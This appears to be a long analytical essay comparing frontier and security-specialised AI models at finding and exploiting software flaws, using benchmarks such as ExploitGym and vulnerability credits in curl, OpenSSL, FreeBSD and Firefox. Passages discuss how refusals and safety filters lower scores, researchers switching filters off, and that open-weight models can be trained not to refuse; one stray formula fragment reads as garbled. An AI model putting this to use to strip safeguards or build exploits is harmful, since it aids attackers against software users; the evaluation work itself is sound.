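In the other test, an informal benchmark called *Will It Mythos?*, price made less difference. Five models tied for the best result, finding four of nine flaws. They included GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, which was the cheapest of the five. With only nine flaws, a score of four is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 70%, so the tie is weak evidence that the models are equally good. It does suggest that cheap models can do better on whole files than Kimi K2's score of zero implies.

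### When the system chooses the functions

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a way to give models single functions without a person choosing them. The company used an open-source coding agent with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The model under test first divided the file into pieces. A separate copy then examined each piece and could look at other files to confirm a suspicion. The FreeBSD file produced 42 pieces, one of which was the flawed function.

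Vidoc ran each model three times on five cases. "Partial" means that the model reported something relevant but did not identify the flaw.

| Project | Type of flaw | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Data copied without a length check | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Missing check combined with number overflow | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Botan | Forged certificate accepted as trusted | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
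| FFmpeg | Mismatched number sizes in a video decoder | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL | Missing check on a digital signature | partial | partial |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and never mentioned the right function, even as a secondary finding. It found the flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, which divided up the file. If the two set-ups were equally good, the chance of all three successes falling in Vidoc's runs would be 1 in 165. Dividing up the file probably made a large difference. GPT-5.4 failed every time with the same system, so the choice of model probably mattered as well.

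Vidoc's results support the claim that restricting access to Mythos Preview didn't prevent others from finding these flaws. Because Vidoc used two of the strongest models then on sale, its results don't show that a small model would have been enough. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* nevertheless presents them, alongside AISLE's, as evidence that small open models can reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased.

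Vidoc also sells software for finding and fixing flaws. It doesn't report how many false alarms the agents raised while examining those pieces. If they had wrongly flagged sound pieces as often as Fort's six models flagged the repaired function, one file would have produced about 27 false alarms. Scanning a file cost up to $30, so scanning all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel could cost about $1 million. A defender would first need to choose which files to scan, as Anthropic did.

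AISLE's scanner, nano-analyzer, is much cheaper, and Fort used it to answer the criticism that he had shown the models where to look. He ran it on the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file, three times with each of six models. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, including two of the three with GPT-5.4-nano, and wrongly reported the flaw in one of 18 runs on the repaired file.

Only three models appear in both of Fort's experiments: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 32B. When he showed them the function directly, they found the flaw in all nine runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version in four of nine. Inside the scanner, they found the flaw in six of nine runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version in one. The scanner's task was harder because it started from the whole file, and whatever reduced its false alarms seems also to have made it miss the real flaw in some runs.

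That false-alarm figure leaves out flaws the scanner wrongly reported elsewhere in the repaired file, because Fort counted a run as correct if the scanner reported nothing related to the known flaw. He had also tuned the scanner's prompts for memory errors in C and C++, which suits a buffer overflow. He reports no similar success with the OpenBSD flaw. For a test on OpenSSL, he chose the flaw that the scanner detected most reliably out of 15 that AISLE had found earlier. GPT-5.4 found it in every run, and GPT-5.4-nano in one of three.

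The strongest evidence that the scanner can find flaws without being shown where to look is its scan of the full FreeBSD kernel. GPT-5.4-nano found a previously unreported memory error about 26 years old, though Fort's team still had to pick it out from irrelevant results. Fort then tried all six models on the file, and each found the error in at least two of three runs. That rate is high partly because he chose a flaw that a weak model had already found, which other weak models are likely to find too.

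Flaws from Anthropic's list have the opposite bias, because the list includes only those that Mythos Preview found. Another model could find just as many flaws in the same project and still do badly on a test made from that list if it found different ones.

### Changing only the model

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) is the closest thing to a fair comparison so far. The study ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on one real codebase, a program that passes requests to language models. The code was public, but no model could have memorised the flaws from a security notice because they had not been published. Every combination used the same scanning system. Each model reviewed its own findings, and a separate process then merged duplicates and tried to confirm the flaws.

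Together the models found 265 confirmed flaws. The best combination found about 60% of them in two runs, and 14% were found by only one model. Frontier models had low rates of false reports but did not find notably more real flaws, and some other models did about as well at roughly a tenth of the cost. These results fit the earlier tests fairly well. The better models may save defenders more time by raising fewer false alarms than by finding more flaws.

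Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested how much the system helped each of four models by comparing a very simple prompt with detailed instructions plus a map of which functions call which others. Flaws scored from 2 points for low severity to 5 for critical. The more detailed set-up raised the score by 86% for Gemma 4 31B, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer-2.5 and only 2% for GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 also produced fewer false alarms. A good system can close part of the gap between cheap and frontier models, at least on this codebase.

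The study doesn't settle the dispute. It covers one codebase, written in TypeScript, where flaws tend to be quite different from memory errors in an operating system. The agent software sometimes changed along with the model. Galea Curmi and Wilde also recorded what each combination cost instead of giving each one the same budget.

In August, Semgrep tested Mythos itself on one type of flaw, in which a user can reach someone else's records by changing an identifier (*We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, 2026). Human reviewers had judged 144 of 275 possible cases in four codebases to be real. Mythos found 20 of those 144, or 13.9%, which put it 15th of 17. Opus 5 found 38.2%, and the open-weight Kimi K3 found up to 24.4%.

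This is weak evidence against Mythos, because Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's product Claude Security, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Semgrep also scored Mythos with an AI judge but the other models with fixed matching rules. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three systems, the share of flaws found varied by a factor of 6.5. The best of the 17 models found 5.7 times as many flaws as the worst. Because the system and the model had effects of similar size, a test that changes both can't show which one caused a difference in results.

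Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that the surge in discoveries after Anthropic's announcement might also partly reflect increased spending, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on searching with them.

A test that settled the dispute would give every model the same system, the same budget and the same codebases, with unpublished flaws in them. A cheap model could spend its budget on many more runs, as a defender would. The test should include Mythos, the best current general models, some cheap ones, and security models alongside their base models. It would be better to run the comparison in two or three systems, because a system tuned for weak models may do little for strong ones.

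Experts who didn't know which model had written a report would then confirm or reject it, with a working demonstration where possible. Each model's score would be the number of confirmed flaws, weighted by severity, together with the number of false alarms and the hours people spent on them. Findings from all the models would go into one pool, so no company's earlier successes determined what counted as a flaw.

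The pool would have to be fairly large. Let d be the share of flaws that only one of two models finds, and δ the difference between the shares that the two models find. The number of flaws needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference is roughly:

n ≈ 8d/δ²

The test needs about 240 flaws if one model finds 40% of them, the other finds 30%, and 30% are found by only one of the two. Galea Curmi and Wilde's 265 flaws would be just enough, but flaws in one codebase tend to resemble each other, so it would be safer to collect them from several.

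## Models trained for security, small and large

Almost all the models in those tests were general, so the results are weak evidence of what security training adds. Such training can teach a model more about flaws, but it can also raise the model's score without teaching it much, by making it less likely to report a doubtful flaw or refuse a request. As in medicine, these effects are easier to tell apart when a model is compared with the base model it was built on, but not every test includes that comparison.

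### Judging single functions

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* that frontier models are not ready. They work for SuperIntel, which made the two specialised models in their test. Both were built from the same open model with 80 billion parameters, but the test did not include that original model. SuperIntel trained its Defense model to judge code and its Attack model to probe running software.

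The team tested the Defense model and six frontier models on 150 functions in C, Java and Python, using the same prompts for every model. A model got credit for finding a flaw only if it also named the exact type of weakness.

| Model | Flaws found (of 78) | Sound functions flagged (of 72) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense | 66 | 7 | 9.7% |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% |
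| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% |

The Defense model raised the fewest false alarms, but four of the frontier models found more flaws. SuperIntel trained it to call a function safe when in doubt, so caution may partly explain why it raised fewer false alarms than those four. A prompt asking Sonnet for only its most confident findings might have had a similar effect.

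The Defense model found two more flaws than Codex 5.3, OpenAI's programming model, and raised four fewer false alarms, so caution doesn't explain its better result. But that is a difference of only six mistakes in 150 functions, which would be statistically significant only if the Defense model had got right every function that Codex got right. GPT-5.4 probably scored poorly partly because Dahiya's team ran it with reasoning switched off.

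Even a 9.7% false positive rate would be too high for scanning a large codebase, though the rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, because this collection includes many repaired versions of flawed functions. The Defense model was also faster, taking 2.3 seconds per function on one graphics processor, compared with 22 for Codex and 70 for Sonnet.

### A better method for the same model

Dahiya and colleagues also built five web applications with 118 known flaws and tested them without showing the model any source code. They compared four methods, and the main results for all four come from the same general-purpose agent, Anthropic's Claude Code.

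Claude Code found 17 of the 118 flaws when given a simple request, and 36 when given a browser it could control and a tool for intercepting web traffic. Keeping those tools and adding a procedure for each type of flaw raised the total to 83. For example, to test whether one customer can read another's records, the agent keeps two accounts logged in and compares what each can see. Claude Code found 68 with the fourth method, in which fixed program code decided whether each suspected flaw was real. The paper's summary gives detection rates of 4–8% for the first method and 10–19% for the second, but 17 and 36 out of 118 are 14% and 31%.

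Giving a general agent better instructions produced the large improvement from 36 to 83, with the same tools. These results support purpose-built systems more than they support the Dahiya team's conclusion that security needs its own foundation models. SuperIntel's own models found about as many flaws as Claude Code when the team swapped them into the fourth method.

The choice of general model also mattered. With the same procedures, Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 flaws and made 45 false reports. It found more flaws than Claude Code on the two smallest applications, but in longer runs it lost track of its task and began testing pages at random.

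SuperIntel used the five applications for both training and testing, so good scores on them from its own models would be weak evidence of how those models would do on unfamiliar software.

### VulnLLM-R

The 150 functions came from the test data for another security model. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared that model with its base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters and doesn't reason at length before answering.

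Nie's team taught it to do so by having it imitate two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They gave each piece of code to both models eight times and kept the shortest reasoning that led to the right answer. When every attempt failed, they added written advice about that type of flaw and asked again, which produced about 30% more usable examples. The small model learned from the full reasoning and then from summaries of it.

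VulnLLM-R identified flaws better than its base model, both of its teacher models and two commercial general models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the gain over the base model came from learning to reason, because the same base model did worse than VulnLLM-R when the team trained it to answer without reasoning.

The paper came out in December 2025, eight months after o3 and ten months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dahiya's team tested much newer frontier models on data from the same collection, but didn't include VulnLLM-R. So VulnLLM-R, a small specialist, beat general models from earlier that year, but how it compares with models from 2026 is unknown.

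The test also resembled the training data. Nie's team removed any test code that shared a run of 20 tokens with the training code, but much of what remained came from the same datasets. The team was surprised that VulnLLM-R did so well on Java, which was missing from its security training. However, all the Java test code came from Juliet, a set of artificial test programs, and the training data included Juliet programs in C and C++, so the model may have learned how Juliet programs present flaws. The Defense model's perfect Java score in Dahiya's test is less impressive for the same reason.

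A second experiment used five real projects that organisers of a US government competition had modified to contain flaws. VulnLLM-R, o3 and Claude ran inside the same scaffold, which picked out functions and fetched related code. VulnLLM-R raised the fewest false alarms and found about as many flaws as the others, except in the web server Nginx, where it found fewer. Nie's team suspects that the general training of o3 and Claude covered how Nginx works. That would make the comparison less fair, but it would also help anyone defending Nginx.

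A flaw counted as found if the model flagged any function that the official repair had changed, which favoured models that flagged a lot of code. In the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, Claude called 1,834 of 3,347 functions vulnerable. Random flagging at that rate would find a flaw whose repair changed two functions about 80% of the time. VulnLLM-R detected flaws about as well with fewer alarms, so its result is better than it looks. However, it had some extra practice with the scaffold, using examples that o3 had produced.

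Nie's team tried to improve the model further with reinforcement learning, but this made it much more likely to call flawed code safe. The model earned the full reward for a flawed function only if it named the exact type of flaw, which was much harder than answering "benign". Security training can therefore lower the false positive rate without improving a model's judgement.

### Security knowledge and analysts' work

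Cisco's Foundation-Sec models cover a wider range of security work. In April 2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) introduced the first, which was based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An instruction-following version came out in August. According to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), it beat Meta's instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at matching vulnerability reports to the underlying type of weakness.

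The win over Llama is decent evidence that security training helped, since both models have the same origin. Beating GPT-4o-mini is little evidence of how the security model compares with frontier models, because GPT-4o-mini was small, cheap and a year old. Matching reports to types of weakness is also a labelling task, and cheap specialised models had already done well at such tasks.

Work that requires more analysis seems to favour general models. *CyberSOCEval*, a 2025 set of tests, covers malware analysis and reasoning about reports of attackers' activity. Larger and newer models tended to do better. But reasoning at length helped models less than it does in mathematics and programming, possibly because nobody had trained them to reason about this kind of evidence. If so, security training could still help.

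Some specialised models have improved quickly. Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Alias Robotics, report in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* that the company's security models solved 6 of 33 hacking challenges in May 2025, 14 in October and 25 in January 2026. A new base model could account for much of this improvement, and general models were also improving quickly on the same challenges.

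### From GPT-5.5-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

A company that owns a frontier model can give security training to a much stronger base than these small specialists have. If most of a specialist's skill comes from its base, the best security models will be both specialised and general, because they will be frontier models with security training, and they will improve whenever a new general model arrives.

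OpenAI has released three such models. In May 2026 it introduced a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, and it says it designed the preview mainly to reduce unnecessary refusals. The full version followed in June, with training meant to make it better at finding flaws and helping to patch them.

According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, another security benchmark, while plain GPT-5.5 scored 63.1%. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, Anthropic's general model Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, and plain GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore led the best general model in that comparison by 1.8 points, about half its 3.8-point lead over plain GPT-5.5.

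GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August. The Next Web interprets the model's mixed results as a sign that it is better at narrow offensive tasks but not at every part of the surrounding work. On OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol beat the previous specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November and says it outperformed its base, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks, Help Net Security reports.

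### How much came from the new general model

OpenAI has reported scores for two generations of its general and security models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a model gets the source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an attack that runs code without permission and reads a secret value. An AI judge then checks that the attack used the intended flaw.

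| | General model | Security version | Gain from specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 30.3% (Sol) | 32.1% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-6 | 42.4% (Astra) | 48.5% | 6.1 points |
| Gain from the new generation | 12.1 points | 16.4 points | |

GPT-6 Cyber scored 18.2 points higher than Sol. The change to a new general model accounts for 12.1 of those points if it is counted before specialisation, or 16.4 if it is counted afterwards, which is between two thirds and nine tenths of the total. Specialisation added the rest, and it added more to the stronger base.

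Plain Astra also beat GPT-5.6-Cyber by 10.3 points. The security model's lead (Δ in T = Δ/r) was 1.8 points, and Astra, the next general model, gained more than six times that. OpenAI was already testing Astra when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber. It had delayed Astra's release a few days earlier because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

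Chance could explain GPT-5.6-Cyber's small lead over Sol. If OpenAI ran each of the 898 tasks once, chance would typically shift the gap between two models by about two points. Chance is less likely to explain the 6.1-point gap between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI has also changed how it runs ExploitGym. In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%, higher than the 32.1% reported for its successor. Yet OpenAI wrote in August that the successor did better, and that it was using a new internal version of the test. The June scores therefore don't belong in the table. But plain GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% in June, 13.6 points less than its security version, which shows that specialisation can add much more than it did in August.

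It isn't clear whether OpenAI kept the August set-up for Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. An easier set-up would inflate the gain from the new generation but would probably affect the 6.1-point gap between these two models less, because both would have benefited. OpenAI also ran each model at its highest public reasoning level, and GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens than Sol, so some of its 1.8-point lead over Sol could come from longer reasoning.

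Scores from outside OpenAI's own tests are lower. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 one two-hour attempt at each of the 898 tasks, and it solved 120 (13.4%). It reached the secret value in 210 tasks (23.4%), but often by attacking a different flaw. OpenAI's figure of 25.95% may be higher because it counted those results or because its runs were longer. Wang's team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its academic members designed the benchmark. The team tested no specialised models.

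ExploitGym measures how well models attack software, usually with standard protections switched off. When Wang's team switched them on and repeated the 120 tasks GPT-5.5 had solved, the model succeeded in only 21. A high score doesn't show that a model writes good patches, and OpenAI's August announcement includes no separate score for patching. Help Net Security mentions patches that GPT-6 Cyber proposed for Firefox, which is a good sign but doesn't allow a comparison with Astra.

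### How refusals distort the comparison

A refused task usually counts as a failed one. Let a be the share of tasks that a model attempts and q its success rate on those. Its score is then:

score = a × q

If GPT-6 Cyber attempts every task and Astra is equally skilled, q is 48.5% for both. Astra would then score 42.4% if it attempted 87% of the tasks, so refusing 13% would explain the whole gap. A refusal rate of less than 6% would explain Sol's gap with GPT-5.6-Cyber. These figures assume that the refused tasks are about as hard as the rest. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, or 4%, in Wang's tests, so a rate of 6% is quite plausible.

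OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber was also better on tasks Astra didn't refuse, so at least some of the gain seems to come from skill. That comparison is imperfect too, because a general model may refuse the most aggressive tasks, which could also be the hardest.

Filters outside the model can also block requests. Wang's team switched these off for its main experiments, in which GPT-5.5 scored 13.4%. When the team switched OpenAI's filters back on, the model made no progress on any exploit, and the filters usually blocked it before it had used any tools. Its score therefore depends on whether the user has unfiltered access.

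GPT-5.4 refused in two or three of every five runs in Dahiya's web tests and kept stopping partway through the detailed procedures, so the team left it out of those results. They also tried to test Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8 but couldn't finish because the models' safeguards repeatedly rejected the requests. A study can therefore end up comparing a specialised model only with the frontier models whose safeguards allow the tests.

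Stopping early is harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The newer model averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for the older one, and often stopped after classing the flaw as unexploitable. Those assessments may have been wrong, or safety training may have made the model quicker to stop.

OpenAI could separate permission from skill by testing a version of each base model trained only to refuse less. The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber comes close to this. Comparing it with plain GPT-5.5 would mostly measure permission, and comparing it with the June version would mostly measure skill. Neither version is fully permissive, since even the June version completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber nearly always completed.

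### Starting from an open-weight model

Companies without a frontier model of their own usually have to start from an open-weight one, as SuperIntel and Cisco did. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that these models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

AISI tested two open-weight models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, including Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

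The gap was wider on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was behind the frontier even then. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind.

AISI did little to adapt the open models to its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A specialist developer would adapt them, and so should be able to close some of the gap. Refusals are also less of an obstacle, since anyone who has a model's parameters can usually train it not to refuse. Open models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

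A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when frontier models improve suddenly. Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 matched on AISI's short tasks, solved 15 ExploitGym tasks. Mythos Preview, announced two months before GLM-5.2 came out, solved 157. If GLM-5.2 is about as good as Opus 4.6 at building exploits, a developer would have to raise its success rate roughly tenfold to match Mythos Preview. The largest improvement OpenAI has reported from specialisation on ExploitGym was about 1.5-fold, from 25.95% to 39.5%.

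## What each approach has found in real software

Most of these tests score a model on known flaws. Nobody has a full list of the flaws in working software, and its maintainers decide whether a report is right. When they accept a report, they usually publish a CVE that names the finder. Anyone can therefore count what each team has found, but comparing the counts is much harder.

AI systems began to find such flaws in 2024. That autumn Big Sleep, an agent from Google's security researchers and Google DeepMind, found a memory error in the database SQLite that existing automated testing had missed, according to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*. In 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The finalists found 86% of the flaws the organisers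 had planted, up from 37% a year earlier.

These systems were purpose-built but used general models for reasoning. Big Sleep ran on Google's Gemini, and the finalists could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In May 2025, the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3, a general model, with no scaffold or tools to find a remotely reachable flaw in the Linux kernel. It produced about one useful report for every 50 useless ones.

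### OpenSSL and FreeBSD

AISLE and Anthropic have both searched OpenSSL, FreeBSD and curl for vulnerabilities. The table shows each company's credits, which AISLE counted from the projects' public advisories.

| Release or period | AISLE | Anthropic's models | Who had searched first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, January 2026 | 12 of 12 | 0 | AISLE |
| OpenSSL, 7 April 2026 | 5 | 1, shared with AISLE | AISLE |
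| FreeBSD, 26 March to 30 April 2026 | 3 | 3 | Anthropic |
| curl, June 2026 | 6 of 18 | 1 | AISLE |
| curl, 2 September 2026 | 6 of 10 | 0 in the last scan before AISLE's | both |

OpenSSL encrypts a large share of web traffic. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (2026) explains that the company measures itself by CVEs partly because the maintainers of projects like OpenSSL have little time and good reason to reject doubtful reports. By Fort's count, AISLE found 20 of the 23 flaws that OpenSSL disclosed in its three releases from September 2025 to April 2026, some of them more than 25 years old.

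That is strong evidence that a purpose-built system can find real flaws in careful code. We can infer little from it about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic announced the model on the day of the April release and AISLE had done most of its work months before. AISLE had reported the one flaw that both it and Anthropic found, and written the fix, 63 days earlier. Fort also accepts that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of OpenSSL it searched.

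In FreeBSD, Anthropic searched first and had already reported its showcase flaw when AISLE found three more. *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* (Fort, 2026) lists the eight advisories that FreeBSD published in April. Three credit AISLE and two credit Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic "using Claude", without saying which Claude model. Fort counts three each by adding the showcase flaw from 26 March to Anthropic's total. AISLE's most serious find lets a rogue device on the same local network take complete control of a machine that asks it for a network address. The showcase flaw is worse because an attacker doesn't have to be on the local network. Anthropic's model also built a working attack for it, which Fort doesn't claim to match.

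Fort thinks it extremely unlikely that Anthropic had found AISLE's three FreeBSD flaws first, because when both companies reported the same OpenSSL flaw, the advisory named both. But an advisory can only credit a team that has sent in a report, and Anthropic has a very long queue of findings to report. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the company's public ledger almost five months after the launch of Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed, 2,736 had reached the ledger, of which 202 were marked as fixed. In 18 cases the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. The lack of credit to Anthropic in the FreeBSD advisories is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview missed AISLE's flaws. AISLE also had more than ten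 further FreeBSD findings that weren't yet public in April.

### What happened at curl

The best-documented case is curl, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about nearly everything that happens to it. The program has about 176,000 lines of code and runs on more than 20 billion devices.

Someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl in May 2026 and sent Stenberg the report, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three others were behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", and he saw no sign that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had.

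Stenberg was less dismissive than that phrase suggests. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with very few false alarms. He wrote that Mythos might be much better on other code, and that any project that hadn't yet used AI tools would probably find huge numbers of flaws with them. He reasonably attributed the short list to earlier AI tools having already found the easy bugs. Over the previous eight to ten months, AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, including perhaps a dozen CVEs.

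But curl still had many vulnerabilities, and its next release, in June, fixed 18 of them, more than any previous release. AISLE (2026) reports that it found six of these and that the AI company with the next most found three. Researchers using Anthropic's models found one, as did researchers using OpenAI's.

On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its system and sent 29 reports. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says six of them became low-severity CVEs within days. Curl's own records support his account where the two overlap. Stenberg (2026), in *[SECURITY ADVISORIES] curl 8.22.0*, announced ten vulnerabilities on 2 September, and curl (2026), the advisory for one of the six, names Fort as the reporter. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable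 releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same thing there and had no idea what AISLE was doing differently.

This is probably the strongest result for purpose-built systems. Stenberg published the empty lists before AISLE had finished, so AISLE couldn't have picked its baseline afterwards, and curl's team judged the reports. But Fort doesn't name the models AISLE used or say how much it spent. Elsewhere he says AISLE can run on widely available or open-source-derived models that the company has fine-tuned, so either the system or the training could explain the result.

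The failure of Anthropic's model to find anything in curl in August turned out to mean very little, because that result describes only one set-up on one day. By October curl had 22 more vulnerabilities to announce, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward by a few weeks, Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. On 5 November an automated scanner from Anthropic sent curl 45 more reports, and Anthropic rated one of them medium and the rest low, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. He calls them claimed vulnerabilities, and after the experience in May it would be unwise to count them all. Even if curl accepts only one in five, Anthropic will have found nine flaws ten weeks after its model found none. Some could be in new code, and a newer model or a better scaffold could explain others.

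### Why the order of scanning matters

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and two scanners would each find 60% of them, independently of each other. The scanner that runs first gets credit for 60 flaws. The second gets credit for only 24, which is 60% of the remaining 40, even though it is just as good.

The second scanner can find flaws that the first missed even if it is worse overall. If it were only half as good and found 30% of flaws, it would still find 12 that the first had missed. A company that searches after a famous rival will therefore nearly always have something to announce. The announcement shows that the two scanners miss different flaws, so defenders should run both, but it doesn't show which scanner is better.

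In Firefox the roles were reversed, and a specialised model found flaws that remained after general models had been used. Anthropic first sent Mozilla the 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and Mozilla then used Mythos Preview. Mozilla says it fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and that Mythos Preview had found 271 of them. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers later searched Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model derived from GPT-6 Astra, and found 81 more flaws that Mozilla rates as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, said these had survived hardening with several generations of frontier models.

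Nobody has published what plain Astra finds in the same version of Firefox, so it is unclear how much GPT-6 Cyber's security training contributed to the 81 flaws. Astra might have found most of them. In Firefox, newer frontier models, with or without security training, kept finding serious flaws in code that earlier ones had already searched. A defender who had stopped at Opus 4.6 would have missed many of these flaws, unless some other system had found them in the meantime.

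### Severity, effort and the choice of target

CVE counts do not reflect severity, since a small mistake in a rare configuration adds as much to the total as a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole machine. All six of AISLE's September findings in curl were low severity, and SecurityWeek notes that no successful attack on any curl flaw has been publicly reported. AISLE has found more serious flaws in other software. In August 2026 it announced six high and critical CVEs in FFmpeg, which Mythos Preview had also searched. One scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

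Severity ratings from the model that found a flaw are not much help. Garrity found that, among the flaws in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's reviewers also lowered many ratings. By late May, they had confirmed 1,726 of 6,202 suspected flaws in open-source projects that had been rated high or critical, and they kept that rating for 1,094 (63%) of the confirmed flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026).

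The amount of effort also varies greatly, and companies seldom publish it. One exception is OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber, which covered 948 potential flaws and cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA (2026). That is nearly $1,300 per potential flaw, including the patches. Fort's cheap scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel cost less than a tenth of that in total. The first Mythos report on curl came from a single scan run as a favour. A company that wants credit in the release notes may search far longer.

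The choice of target also affects these comparisons. AISLE's cover OpenSSL, FreeBSD and curl, while OpenAI showcased Firefox and Linux. Companies tend to publicise the projects where they did well. Browsers and kernels are also huge and change constantly, so they have more serious flaws left to find than a program like curl, where Stenberg's team has rewritten each surviving line of code about four times on average.

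An academic tally could correct for some of this. The Vulnerability Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, tracks public CVEs that AI agents have found and ranks the finders in eight categories. Fort reports that AISLE came first in three: total confirmed vulnerabilities, range of types, and coverage of the most dangerous types. Anthropic came first in one and Google in another. In a forum comment, Fort says AISLE outranks Anthropic in four of the eight, including the number of critical flaws.

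That is a respectable result for a company of a few dozen people, but the categories reward volume and publicity. A team gets credit only for flaws that are public and that someone has attributed to an AI agent. Anthropic had put barely a tenth of its claimed findings in its ledger, so the ranking partly measures how quickly each company gets its reports through to maintainers. That speed helps defenders, but it is different from the ability to find flaws. The ranking also compares companies that differ in model, system, staff and money, so AISLE's first place can't show that a specialised model beats a general one.

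### Firms with and without Mythos Preview

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which firms got access to Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares firms that had access with firms that didn't, using data on about 177,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026.

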